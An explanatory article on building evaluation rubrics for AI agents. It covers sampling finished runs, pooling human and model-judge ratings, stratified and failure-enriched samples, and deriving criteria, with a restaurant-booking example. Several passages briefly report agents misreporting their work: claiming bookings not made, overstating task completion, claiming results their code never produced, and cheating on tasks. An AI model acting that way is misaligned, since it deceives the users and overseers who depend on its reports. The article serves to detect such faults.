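# Building evaluation rubrics for AI agents from sampled tasks and combined human and model ratings

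## What an agent rubric is and how one is built from finished tasks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads what they return, and continues until it has a result to hand over. A rubric for an agent is a written set of criteria for grading its work, with a rule that turns the grades on those criteria into a score or a pass/fail verdict. Developers use rubrics to compare models, decide whether a new version is fit for release, and monitor agents already in use. One way to write a rubric is for people to read a sample of the agent's finished tasks, work out what separates the good work from the bad, and turn those differences into criteria.

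A grader grades a run, the full record of an agent working on one task. The AI company Anthropic calls this record a transcript and includes in it the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Other writers call it a trace or trajectory. The whole record matters because an agent can write "your table is booked" without having called the booking tool.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which a grader marks yes or no or scores on a scale. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow long written instructions, has 824 criteria, about 13 per task. About 72% of them are for outcomes that must occur, such as a meeting at the required time, and the rest are for outcomes that must not, such as an email that the rules forbid.

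People or models can grade a run. A human rater may be an expert, a user or a paid reviewer. A model judge is a language model that receives the run and the rubric and returns a verdict. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as office coworkers, the judge reads what the run left behind, marks each criterion pass, fail or undecidable, and quotes its evidence. Ordinary code then looks up every quotation and penalizes the judge for any it cannot find. Model judges can read far more runs than people can, but a confident closing message can mislead them, which is a reason to use human raters too.

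### Why a test of task success is often not enough

The simplest grader is code that checks the end state, such as whether the booking is in the database or the software passes its tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such graders as fast, cheap, objective and very good at verifying outcomes, but brittle when judging behaviour.

Software is a good place to measure what tests miss, because most projects have both tests and maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into the project. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, the nonprofit research group METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests for those changes, which it never saw, in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 runs, one per task, and asked whether a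 maintainer could merge the change without substantial further work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

The staff had in effect used a rubric with five yes/no criteria: core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting, and other code quality. A change had to meet all five. The four changes that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

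Four runs are a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing changes were mergeable, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four were. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have high standards for documentation and testing.

The group returned to the question in March 2026 with more data and better-placed reviewers. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five models, without telling them which changes came from an AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage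 points below the test score, and about half of the test-passing changes would not have been merged. The results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because these changes were far smaller, averaging about 17 lines in the human version against more than 500 before.

When experts reviewed work that their own projects had once accepted, they approved 68% of it, which makes it harder to treat human ratings as the truth.

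Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in that study, and models have improved a great deal since. The closest evidence for newer models is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark whose rubrics are written by open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. This is a weighted rubric score in which a change gets zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers consider a blocker, so it is not a merge rate.

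*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a blocker from the benchmark's first version. The task asked for one helper function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result looks identical on screen, and a test of behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changes where the helper prints, only the first line will go to the new place.

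Tests can also reject good solutions. Developers write them to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

How the agent got its result also matters. In July 2026 the technology news site eWeek reported METR's estimate of how long a task, in human working time, one OpenAI model could handle. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Someone has to look at what the agent did during the runs to know which attempts involved cheating.

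### A restaurant reservation agent

Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, the guide to a grading tool, uses the simpler example of an agent that takes restaurant reservations. Dinner service runs from 17:00 to 22:00, the largest party is eight, and guests can book up to 30 days ahead. The rubric has six criteria: recognising what the guest wants, using the tools correctly, enforcing the restaurant's rules, gathering the necessary details, communicating clearly, and general quality. A model judge scores each from 1 to 5. The tool turns the scores into a weighted average with a maximum of 1, and by default a run passes at 0.5.

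In one run, a guest asks for a table for four on Friday at 7:30 pm. The agent books it and confirms the details, and the run scores 0.94. In another, a guest asks for a table for 12 on Saturday. The agent books it and sends a clear confirmation message, but the run scores 0.35.

A test that searched the restaurant's system for a Saturday booking for 12 would pass the second run, since the booking is there. A programmer should add the limit of eight to the test, because code can compare two numbers more reliably than any judge. But the judge in Microsoft's example also objected that the agent never settled on a time, and that it neither declined the request nor offered to split the party. It is hard to write a database query that checks whether an agent made a decent offer to a party of 12.

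### One run through the whole procedure

If the restaurant has no rubric yet, it can build one from the agent's past work. It samples finished tasks, derives criteria from them, has people and a model rate the tasks, combines the ratings and checks their spread. It then freezes the rubric and monitors it.

Suppose the agent finished 3,000 runs in the past month. The team draws 60 of them, including the run with the party of 12. A reviewer reads that run and notes that the agent broke the limit on party size and booked without a time. The team collects similar notes on other runs and sorts them all into criteria. The first note goes under enforcing the rules and the second under gathering details.

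A model can also draft the criteria. Microsoft's tool does this from the agent's instructions or other reference documents. It can add past runs to ground the draft in real use, but it does not accept past runs alone. Past runs alone could make an agent's mistakes look like normal practice. If the agent had booked every oversized party, for example, the limit of eight would appear only in the instructions.

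Next, three people and two model judges score the run on every criterion. On enforcing the rules, the people give 1, 1 and 2, and the judges give 1 and 4. The team combines these five scores into a pooled label, a single value that represents all the raters. The mean is 1.8 and the median is 1.

Neither number shows that one grader rated the run as fine, so the team also computes the spread, here the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The spread is 3 on a scale only 4 points wide, which is large enough for someone to read the reasons behind the scores. The judge that gave a 4 had relied on the polite confirmation and overlooked the party size in the tool call. Because the three people agree closely, the fault is probably in the judge or its instructions, and the criterion can stay as it is. If the people had disagreed, the team would have checked the criterion's wording first.

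After some rounds of this, the team tests the rubric on a calibration set of runs with human labels, preferably including some that weren't used to write the rubric. Microsoft likewise advises running a small evaluation to check whether the scores match the team's own judgement. The team then freezes the rubric, fixing the wording, the pass rule, the choice of judge and the judge's instructions under a single version number. Otherwise, a rise in scores between March and June could just as easily come from a more lenient rubric as from a better agent.

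From then on, the judge grades new runs as they arrive, and the team watches for a fall in scores. Since the judge's grading may drift, the team periodically has it rescore an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labelled runs.

### Combining criteria and combining raters

"Combining ratings" can mean two different operations. A pass rule combines one grader's answers on different criteria into a single result for a run, for example by taking a weighted average or requiring every criterion to pass. Pooling combines several graders' answers to the same question about the same run into one answer, using a mean, a median or a majority vote.

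With weighted averages the order of the two makes no difference. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that rater $i$ gives on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of the criterion, with all weights adding up to 1. If all $n$ raters score every criterion, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j w_j s_{ij} = \sum_j w_j \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ij}\right).$$

Under other rules the order can reverse the verdict. Take three raters, two criteria, and a pass rule under which both criteria must pass:

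| | Asked no needless questions | Confirmed the details | Both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | fail | pass | fail |
| Rater B | pass | fail | fail |
| Rater C | pass | pass | pass |
| Majority | pass | pass | fail |

If a team first takes the majority rating on each criterion, both criteria pass, and so does the run. If the team first applies the pass rule to each rater's answers, the run fails for two of the three raters and therefore fails overall, even though the six answers are the same. The written rubric should therefore state the order of these two steps alongside the pass rule.

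### Correct passed and flawed caught

A finished rubric can fail good runs or pass bad ones, and each error needs its own measure. "Correct passed" is the share of good runs that the rubric passes. "Flawed caught" is the share of bad runs that it fails, and one minus this share is the false-pass rate. A run counts as good or bad according to some reference, usually human labels, which the maintainers' 68% suggests are noisy.

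*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two model judges on 62 runs, 10 good and 52 bad, from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. One judge uses G-Eval, an established method of grading with a language model. The other uses RubricForge, the paper's own method, with a rubric that directs the judge to evidence inside the run.

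| | G-Eval | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs passed | 2 | 2 |
| Good runs failed (false fails) | 8 | 8 |
| Bad runs passed (false passes) | 9 | 6 |
| Bad runs failed | 43 | 46 |
| Correct passed | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Flawed caught | 43/52 = 83% | 46/52 = 88% |

RubricForge was right on 77% of the 62 runs and G-Eval on 73%, a difference of three runs. But both judges failed eight of the ten good runs, and only two of the eight runs that RubricForge passed were good. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, since a judge that failed all 62 runs without reading them would have been right on 84%.

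The paper describes a false pass as dangerous and a false fail as merely wasteful. For the reservation agent, this seems right most of the time. After a false pass, 12 people arrive at a restaurant that cannot seat them, and the fault stays in the agent because nobody looks for it. After a false fail, somebody spends a few minutes reviewing a sound run. False fails become more serious if developers also use the verdicts to train the agent or choose between versions of it, because they then push the agent away from good behaviour.

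Some false fails come from criteria that are unfair to the agent. *CoworkerBench* counts a failed criterion against the agent only if, among other conditions, the agent could have known what it had to do and the relevant situation came up in the run. For example, a request for a table for four doesn't test how the agent handles a party of 12. Lu and colleagues check for both false passes and false fails before a rubric goes into use. The task writer acts as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get a bad solution past the criteria, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it.

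The number of errors of each kind also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the reservation agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 950 right, and the rubric passes 90% of correct runs and catches 88% of flawed ones. The rubric will pass 6 flawed runs and fail 95 correct ones. Only 44 of the 139 runs it fails are flawed, so someone reviewing the failures will spend about two thirds of their time on correct runs.

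## Choosing which finished tasks to sample, and how many

A team samples finished runs to discover what can go wrong, so that it can write criteria, and to estimate how often things go wrong. A sample that suits one purpose can be poor for the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on evaluating software agents, recommends first reading about a hundred runs to find the kinds of failure, but warns that estimating how common each kind is "requires a separate sampling design".

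### Random samples and the faults they miss

In a simple random sample, every run in the log has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the log, with no adjustment. But random samples often miss rare faults.

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs. A randomly chosen run is free of it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs are all free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

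$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one faulty run is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. For the restaurant's sample of 60, the chance is 70%. The number of runs needed to have a chance $P$ of including a fault that occurs at rate $p$ is $\ln(1-P)/\ln(1-p)$, rounded up. For a 95% chance of including this fault, the formula gives 148.3, so the team needs 149 runs.

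| Fault occurs in | Chance of seeing it in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |

For rare faults the last column is close to $3/p$, so a fault half as common takes twice as much reading.

These numbers are minimums, partly because reviewers can miss a fault that is in the sample. The 95% also applies to only one fault. If ten unrelated faults each occur in 2% of runs, the chance that all ten appear among 149 runs is only about 60%. A reviewer who wants to see a fault twice before writing a criterion for it needs 236 runs for the same 95% chance.

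Real data fit the formula well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied 26 detailed error labels to 3,211 failed runs in which several models debated an answer. The researchers then drew smaller samples, ten at each size, and counted how many of the labels appeared. They also report how many runs had each label, so the formula can predict those counts.

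| Runs sampled | Labels expected from the formula | Labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 81% |
| 200 | 91% | 92% |
| 500 | 95% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 99% |

(The predictions for the larger samples account for drawing without replacement.) Fifty runs were enough to find all six broad categories of labels. The last labels to appear were very rare, with one occurring in five of the 3,211 runs and another in only one. Trying to find every label would be a poor use of reviewers' time, unless a rare label marks a fault that does serious harm.

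### Stratified samples

To draw a stratified sample, the team divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose 150 of the restaurant's 3,000 runs are requests for parties of more than eight. A random sample of 60 runs contains three of these requests on average, but about one sample in 22 contains none. The team can guarantee three by drawing them separately, or take 20 if it wants to study how the agent refuses. It can group runs by any feature known before grading, such as request type, model version, run length or the tools called.

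If the team samples each group in proportion to its size, the sample's failure rate still needs no adjustment and is usually more precise. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, measured the gain by using 58 past evaluations of software agents to test how well a small part of a benchmark predicts an agent's success rate on the whole. Grouping tasks by whether the agent had previously passed or failed them cut the median error by 31–51% compared with random selection. But in samples of 5% or 10% of the tasks, even the best of the simple methods had a worst-case error of up to 14% on a typical draw and 35% on an unlucky one, because the choice within each group was still random.

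Choosing the tasks on which the agent's past behaviour had been most typical of its group worked better. That makes sense for tracking a success rate, but a team looking for unusual faults would leave out the runs it most needs.

The evidence for stratifying is weaker when the goal is to discover criteria. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a system of language models read software agents' runs and build a list of behaviour categories. They compared random sampling with three alternatives, including strata made by automatically grouping similar runs. No method was consistently best, and random sampling reached its stopping point after the fewest runs. Automatic groups may not correspond to the agents' faults. A restaurant that knows its agent struggles with large parties has a much better reason to stratify by party size.

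Evaluators can also use strata to allocate human reviewers' time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where a model judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviewing time when the judge is good on some dimensions and poor on others.

### Failure-enriched samples and how to undo the enrichment

If only a few runs fail, a random sample will consist mostly of runs without failures. A failure-enriched sample includes extra runs with an easily detected sign of trouble, such as a tool error, a complaint or a low score from a model judge. Reviewers see more failures per hour, but the sample's failure rate is higher than the rate across all runs.

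Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs carry a flag. The team grades 50 flagged runs and finds 30 failures, then grades 50 unflagged runs and finds 5. The raw failure rate is 35 out of 100, or 35%. To correct it, the team weights each graded run by the number of runs it stands for. A flagged run stands for $100/50=2$ runs and an unflagged run for $900/50=18$. If group $h$ has $N_h$ runs, of which the team graded $n_h$ and failed $f_h$, the estimate is

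$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\frac{f_h}{n_h}=\frac{100\times\frac{30}{50}+900\times\frac{5}{50}}{1000}=\frac{60+90}{1000}=15\%.$$

So an estimated 90 of the 150 failures are in unflagged runs. A team that graded only flagged runs would find the other 60 but couldn't estimate how many it had missed.

Weighting removes the bias but not the uncertainty. Each failure among the unflagged runs moves the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, and there are only five of them. The table compares three ways of spending 100 gradings on this log, using the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. (The figures treat the log as very large.)

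| Graded runs | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 15 | 3.6 points |
| 10 flagged, 90 unflagged | 15 | 3.2 points |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 35 | 3.9 points |

The enriched sample gives reviewers more than twice as many failures to learn from, but a slightly worse estimate of how often the agent fails.

Enrichment can improve the estimate too, if failures are rare and the flag is good. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested designs that pick suspicious-looking items more often, then weight the results to compensate. They tested these on classifiers, not agents. On images of handwritten digits, with a 1% error rate, combining this weighted sampling with strata cut the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling,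 using the same 100 labels. On credit data with a 19% error rate, the gain was only a factor of 1.4. In one medical dataset, the suspicion score matched the real errors poorly, and using it without strata gave slightly worse results than random sampling.

The weights work only if every run that might be a failure has some chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on estimating very low failure rates, therefore mixes some ordinary random draws into its enriched sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight.

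The same weights apply when a team measures how many failures its judge catches. If the judge catches 27 of the 30 flagged failures but only 2 of the 5 unflagged ones, its unweighted catch rate is 29 out of 35, or 83%. The weighted rate is $(27\times2+2\times18)/150$, or 60%. It is lower because the judge misses more of the unflagged failures, which make up a larger share of failures in the log than in the sample.

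Enrichment also changes the mix of failures. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a model judge for the psychological safety of chatbots, whose developers tripled all the failures in its training data. Most of those failures concerned advice or boundaries, so the judge learned to fail runs indiscriminately on these two grounds and ranked runs less accurately than before. Adding extra copies of only the rarer kinds of failure fixed the problem. Similarly, if a team derives criteria from flagged runs and most flags come from tool errors, most of the criteria will also come from tool errors.

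### Why successful runs belong in the sample

Some teams read only failed runs. *TraceSIR* (2026), a system that writes reports on agent failures, used 50 randomly chosen failed runs from each of three benchmarks. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but a rubric also has to pass good runs, and a sample of only failed runs can't show which faults are harmless.

Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how each had ended, and 91% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while sticking to a wrong framing of the question appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Someone who read only failures would see many reasoning errors and might well make them grounds for failing a run, even though they didn't distinguish successful debates from failed ones.

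The label "success" also comes from the team's existing check, and a simple database check would count the booking for 12 as a success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification or needed an unexplained retry, because without them "failure" would cover only what the current check can detect.

### Saturation as a stopping rule

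A team can read runs until new ones stop adding criteria, rather than fixing the number in advance. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method sociologists developed in the 1960s. Researchers label incidents in their material, group the labels into categories, and keep collecting material until the categories stop changing. In *AgentRx* (2026), people followed the same rule, annotating failed agent runs until further runs showed no new kinds of failure.

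Lu and colleagues gave the rule specific numbers. Their system reads runs in batches of 30 and stops when new categories make up less than 20% of its changes to the list for two batches in a row. In three example cases, it stopped after three, four and six batches, or about 90 to 180 runs. But the stopping point depends heavily on the threshold. With one of the models they used, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added an average of seven batches, or 210 runs.

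The list of faults may be incomplete even when recent runs have revealed nothing new. A fault that occurs in 2% of runs has a 30% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 60. If 60 new, randomly chosen runs reveal no new faults, all the undiscovered faults together could still affect nearly 5% of runs, at 95% confidence. In a separate test on three sets of runs that experts had already analysed, the categories from Lu and colleagues' system covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types on the experts' lists.

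The number of faults seen in exactly one run is a better guide than a stretch of runs with no new faults. Dividing that number by the total number of runs estimates how many new faults to expect in the next run, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If three faults have each appeared in only one of 60 runs, the team can expect a new fault about every 20 runs. It can then decide whether finding the next one is worth the reading time.

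Saturation also holds only for the kind of work in the sample. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, applied an existing list of 14 failure modes to 881 runs and let a model propose up to two more for each run. The model proposed "overstatement of task completion" 122 times. A model asked for new categories is likely to produce some, so a few of its proposals may be existing failure modes under new names. Even so, if a restaurant starts taking deposits, its agent will probably fail in ways that last year's sample could not contain.

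### How many runs people use

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 runs in each of three datasets for *AutoLibra*, a method that turns people's comments on runs into criteria, and kept 80 of them for building. In later experiments they used 18 runs per round. RubricForge, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, built its rubric from 85 of 173 labelled runs. The detection formula shows how common a fault must be for samples of these sizes to have a 95% chance of containing it.

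| Source | Runs used for building | Fault frequency needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, later experiments | 18 | 15% |
| *TraceSIR*, per benchmark | 50 | 5.8% of failed runs |
| Zhu and colleagues, main experiments | 80 | 3.7% |
| RubricForge | 85 | 3.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 90–180 | 3.3–1.7% |

These samples can find common faults but will often miss one that affects one run in a hundred. Neither their sizes nor those recommended in published advice come from an experiment showing that they were enough. Arize's *How to build agent evals from traces*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools, suggests starting with 50 to 100 labelled examples and says there is no universal minimum. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the common advice to read at least a hundred runs "an unmeasured protocol choice".

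Evaluators often have time to read more runs. Annotators for Zhu and colleagues spent less than five minutes on each run, and at that pace 149 runs take about 12 hours.

### Building, selection and test runs

A rubric will look better than it is if the team tests it on the runs used to build it. Teams usually avoid this by dividing the labelled runs into three sets. They derive criteria from the building set, use the selection set to choose between versions of the rubric, and grade the test set only once the rubric is final.

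The runs used to select a rubric can't also be used to test it, because the version that scores best on them does so partly by luck. RubricForge used 85 runs to build rubrics, 26 to select one and 62 to test it. The selected rubric beat the starting rubric by 12 percentage points on the selection runs and by 5 on the test runs. Each gap amounts to only three runs, so the drop from 12 to 5 points could be chance, but selecting the top scorer tends to cause such a drop.

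All runs of the same task must go into the same set. Suppose the log contains five runs of a request for a Saturday table for 12, with three in the building set and two in the test set. Someone may write the criterion "offers two tables of six" after reading the first three. It will work on the other two but be useless for a party of 15. The test would then measure how well the rubric handles requests that were used to build it, when the team wants to know how well it handles new ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* therefore assigned whole tasks to each set, while keeping the share of successful runs similar across sets. Zhu and colleagues held out individual runs at random and found that their criteria covered the held-out comments less than 5% worse than the others. If some tasks had runs in both sets, the gap for new tasks could be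 larger.

Repeated runs also add less information than their number suggests. If each task has $m$ runs and the results of two runs of the same task have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating a failure rate $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 tasks, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 150 runs are worth 50. Detection suffers as well. If a fault depends entirely on the request and 2% of requests trigger it, those 150 runs have a 45% chance of containing it, where 150 separate requests would have a 95% chance.

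A restaurant's log has no task numbers, so the team has to group the runs itself, putting a guest's retries and near-identical requests together. It can then oversample certain kinds of runs as heavily as it likes in the set used to build the rubric. In the test set, it must record each run's chance of selection so that it can weight the results.

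## Deriving criteria from the sampled runs

A reviewer's note describes one run, but a criterion has to apply to runs nobody has read yet. Suppose the note is "booked a table for 12 although the limit is eight". The criterion could be "refuses parties of more than eight", "enforces the restaurant's rules" or "follows its instructions". The first is so narrow that it would miss a booking that broke a different rule, such as one for 23:00, and the last is so broad that it would group that booking with a badly worded email. The rubric's writer has to decide how broad to make the criterion for each note, then check that the full list covers everything important.

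People can do all of this by hand. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, three experts each labelled every sampled run against a list of failure types, then added, merged and clarified types until they agreed. They had to use code and logs as well as the agent's final report, because an agent could claim a result that its code never produced. A model judge then applied the finished list to 800 runs.

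One fault often causes others. If the agent misreads the party size, it will book the wrong table and then send the wrong confirmation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends counting only the earliest fault in such a chain and keeping the rest as descriptive tags. Otherwise, one misreading would be counted as three separate problems.

Newer methods give part of this work to a language model. The model can start from people's comments on runs, runs with a known outcome, or the agent's instructions.

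### Criteria from people's comments

Most people find it easier to comment on a run than to write a criterion, and AutoLibra, a method developed by Zhu and colleagues, requires only comments from them. For web agents, a text game and simulated social conversations, five of the researchers read runs step by step and wrote one comment on each. Each comment had to name specific things that the agent did well or badly. For CoGym, where an agent works alongside a person on tasks such as planning a trip, the team used 197 runs with comments from the users.

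A model then splits each comment into separate points and finds the part of the run that each point refers to. The result is a list of triples, each with a behaviour, the feedback on it and a sign. One CoGym user wrote that the agent had produced a consistent holiday plan but had frozen in the last couple of minutes. That comment yields two triples:

| Behaviour | Feedback | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives | The itinerary is consistent | + |
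| The agent stops responding near the end | The agent froze | − |

On average, a comment contains one or two such points.

Next, a model groups the triples from all the runs, positive and negative together. Another user's praise for quickly writing and running a Python script belongs with the complaint about freezing because both concern responsiveness, even though the tasks and signs differ. Zhu and colleagues first tried K-means, a standard clustering method, but it mostly grouped the triples by task. For the restaurant, that would give one criterion for birthday parties and another for cancellations, even though the agent's fault in both might be misreading dates. They therefore had the model group only very similar behaviours, but allowed a group to span different websites and characters.

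Each group becomes a criterion with a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. One criterion for web agents covers whether the agent used the right buttons, links and text boxes. Its good behaviours include using a site's search bar to look for news about Brexit. When the researchers removed the example behaviours, the criteria matched up to 30% fewer of the points that CoGym users had made.

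### Choosing a set by coverage and redundancy

The same comments can produce four broad criteria or thirteen narrow ones. To compare such sets, a model judge scores every run on every criterion as +1, −1 or not applicable. Each +1 or −1 is a trait of the run. Another model then compares the traits with the points in the human comment and looks for matches with the same sign. Two measures follow:

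$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{human points that match a trait}}{\text{all human points}},\qquad \text{redundancy}=\frac{\text{traits that match no human point}}{\text{all traits}}.$$

In the paper's example, an agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, and it saved a chicken stew. The human rater commented that the recipe contained no chicken breast or quinoa and that the agent had found it efficiently. The judge returned four traits: the agent used a correct search query, it used the correct buttons, it selected the wrong item, and the recipe did not meet the request. The last trait matches the complaint about ingredients. No trait matches the praise for efficiency, because the judge had marked the efficiency criterion as not applicable. Coverage is therefore 50%, since one of the rater's two points was matched, and redundancy is 75%, since three of the four traits matched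 neither point.

Both numbers are easy to misread in this example. The rubric did have a criterion for efficiency, so the missed point reflects a disagreement with the judge, not a gap in the list. The three "redundant" traits may be accurate and distinct even though the commenter didn't mention them. If a typical comment makes 1.5 points and six criteria apply to a run, redundancy will be about 75% even if all six are useful. Redundancy can help a team choose between sets tested on the same comments, but zero isn't a sensible target.

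Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 criteria each. They keep the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, and choose the one with the lowest redundancy. For example, if sets of 6, 8 and 11 criteria have coverage of 84%, 87% and 87.5%, they drop the set of 6, then choose the set of 8 if it is less redundant than the set of 11. They then try new sets within two criteria of the chosen set's size, and the process usually settles within three rounds.

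Coverage levelled off at about 6 to 10 criteria. The best sets covered 60% of the human points on Sotopia, the benchmark of social conversations, and 88% on two benchmarks for web agents. Coverage dropped only slightly on held-out runs.

Human reviewers checked samples of the models' work and found that 95% of the triples, 92% of the judge's scores, and 90% of the matches between traits and comments were fully correct. Nobody checked the grouping, the step that creates the criteria, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. The only evidence for the grouping is therefore the coverage it achieves, which depends on the matches, and about one in ten of those has an error.

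Comparing AutoLibra's criteria with experts' lists for the same benchmarks shows what the comments missed. For WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, experts had classed 44% of failures as "navigation stuck". AutoLibra split this into four more specific criteria, such as recovering from errors and avoiding unnecessary steps. But it produced no criterion for misreading the screen, which accounted for 25% of failures on the experts' list. The commenters had read the runs as text, without screenshots. On Sotopia, AutoLibra missed the experts' criteria for social rules and relationships, which concern rarer behaviour.

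The restaurant would have a similar problem if it relied on guests' comments, because guests see the agent's messages but not its tool calls or instructions. The guest who booked for 12 would probably have praised the fast service. A staff member has to comment on that run for the rubric to include the limit on party size.

Some evidence also suggests that criteria derived from comments can improve an agent. In each of three rounds, the researchers commented on 18 runs of a puzzle game, derived new criteria, and used the scores to revise the agent's prompt. The rounds produced 11 criteria in total, from comments on only 6 of the game's 40 tasks. The agent's success rate across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, although nobody had optimised for it directly. It then dipped in the third round, when the agent began to overthink.

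### Criteria when people give only a rating

Many users leave a thumbs-down or two stars with no explanation. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to generate possible criteria, then uses the ratings to decide which to keep.

By default, the model writes ten single criteria and five longer rubrics, and the method adds two judges tuned on the rated examples. A library of 48 existing text measures supplies more candidates. A search step narrows these to 30, and the method scores every rated example with each one. A regression then weights the candidates by how well their scores predict the ratings.

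The regression is partial least squares. Let $X$ be the table of scores, with one row per example and one column per criterion, each column standardised to the same mean and spread. Let $y$ be the human ratings, centred on their mean. The method finds the weights $w$, scaled to length 1, that maximise

$$\operatorname{cov}(Xw,\,y)^2.$$

The solution is proportional to $X^{\top}y$, so each criterion's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three criteria have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method keeps the five criteria with the largest absolute weights and fits the regression again. Finally, it removes any model-written criterion with a negative weight.

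An ordinary regression would estimate each criterion's effect with all the others held fixed, and would need many more ratings to do so reliably. Partial least squares can work with few ratings because it doesn't separate the effects this way, but it therefore counts overlapping criteria more than once. If the model proposes both "polite" and "courteous", each gets its full weight.

Ryan and colleagues measured success by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the scores put in the same order as people did, minus the share in the opposite order. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics scored higher than every alternative on all five tasks, with values from 0.145 to 0.382. At the highest value, the scores put about 69% of pairs in the same order as people did, ignoring ties. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the method failed on CoGym, which had only 37 ratings for training. Its τ there was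 −0.03, compared with 0.20 for a judge that simply followed the original instructions for human raters.

On the three larger datasets, results stopped improving after about 80 ratings, but results can level off while a rubric is still poor. On one of those datasets, where the task was to predict which code suggestions programmers would accept, τ never got far above 0.15.

The closest test to the reservation agent used 200 runs of 25 airline tasks from τ-bench, with true outcomes in place of ratings. The regression chose five criteria, two of which then had negative weights and were dropped. The other three concerned membership benefits, handing the customer to a human at the right time, and following the airline's policy. Ryan and colleagues suspect that criteria can reflect chance patterns in the data when all the runs come from so few tasks, and they recommend that a person review the result.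 But when the researchers used the three criteria to optimise an agent's prompt, the agent's success rate on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising on the true outcomes instead gave 68%, and the difference between 68% and 72% is well within the margin of error.

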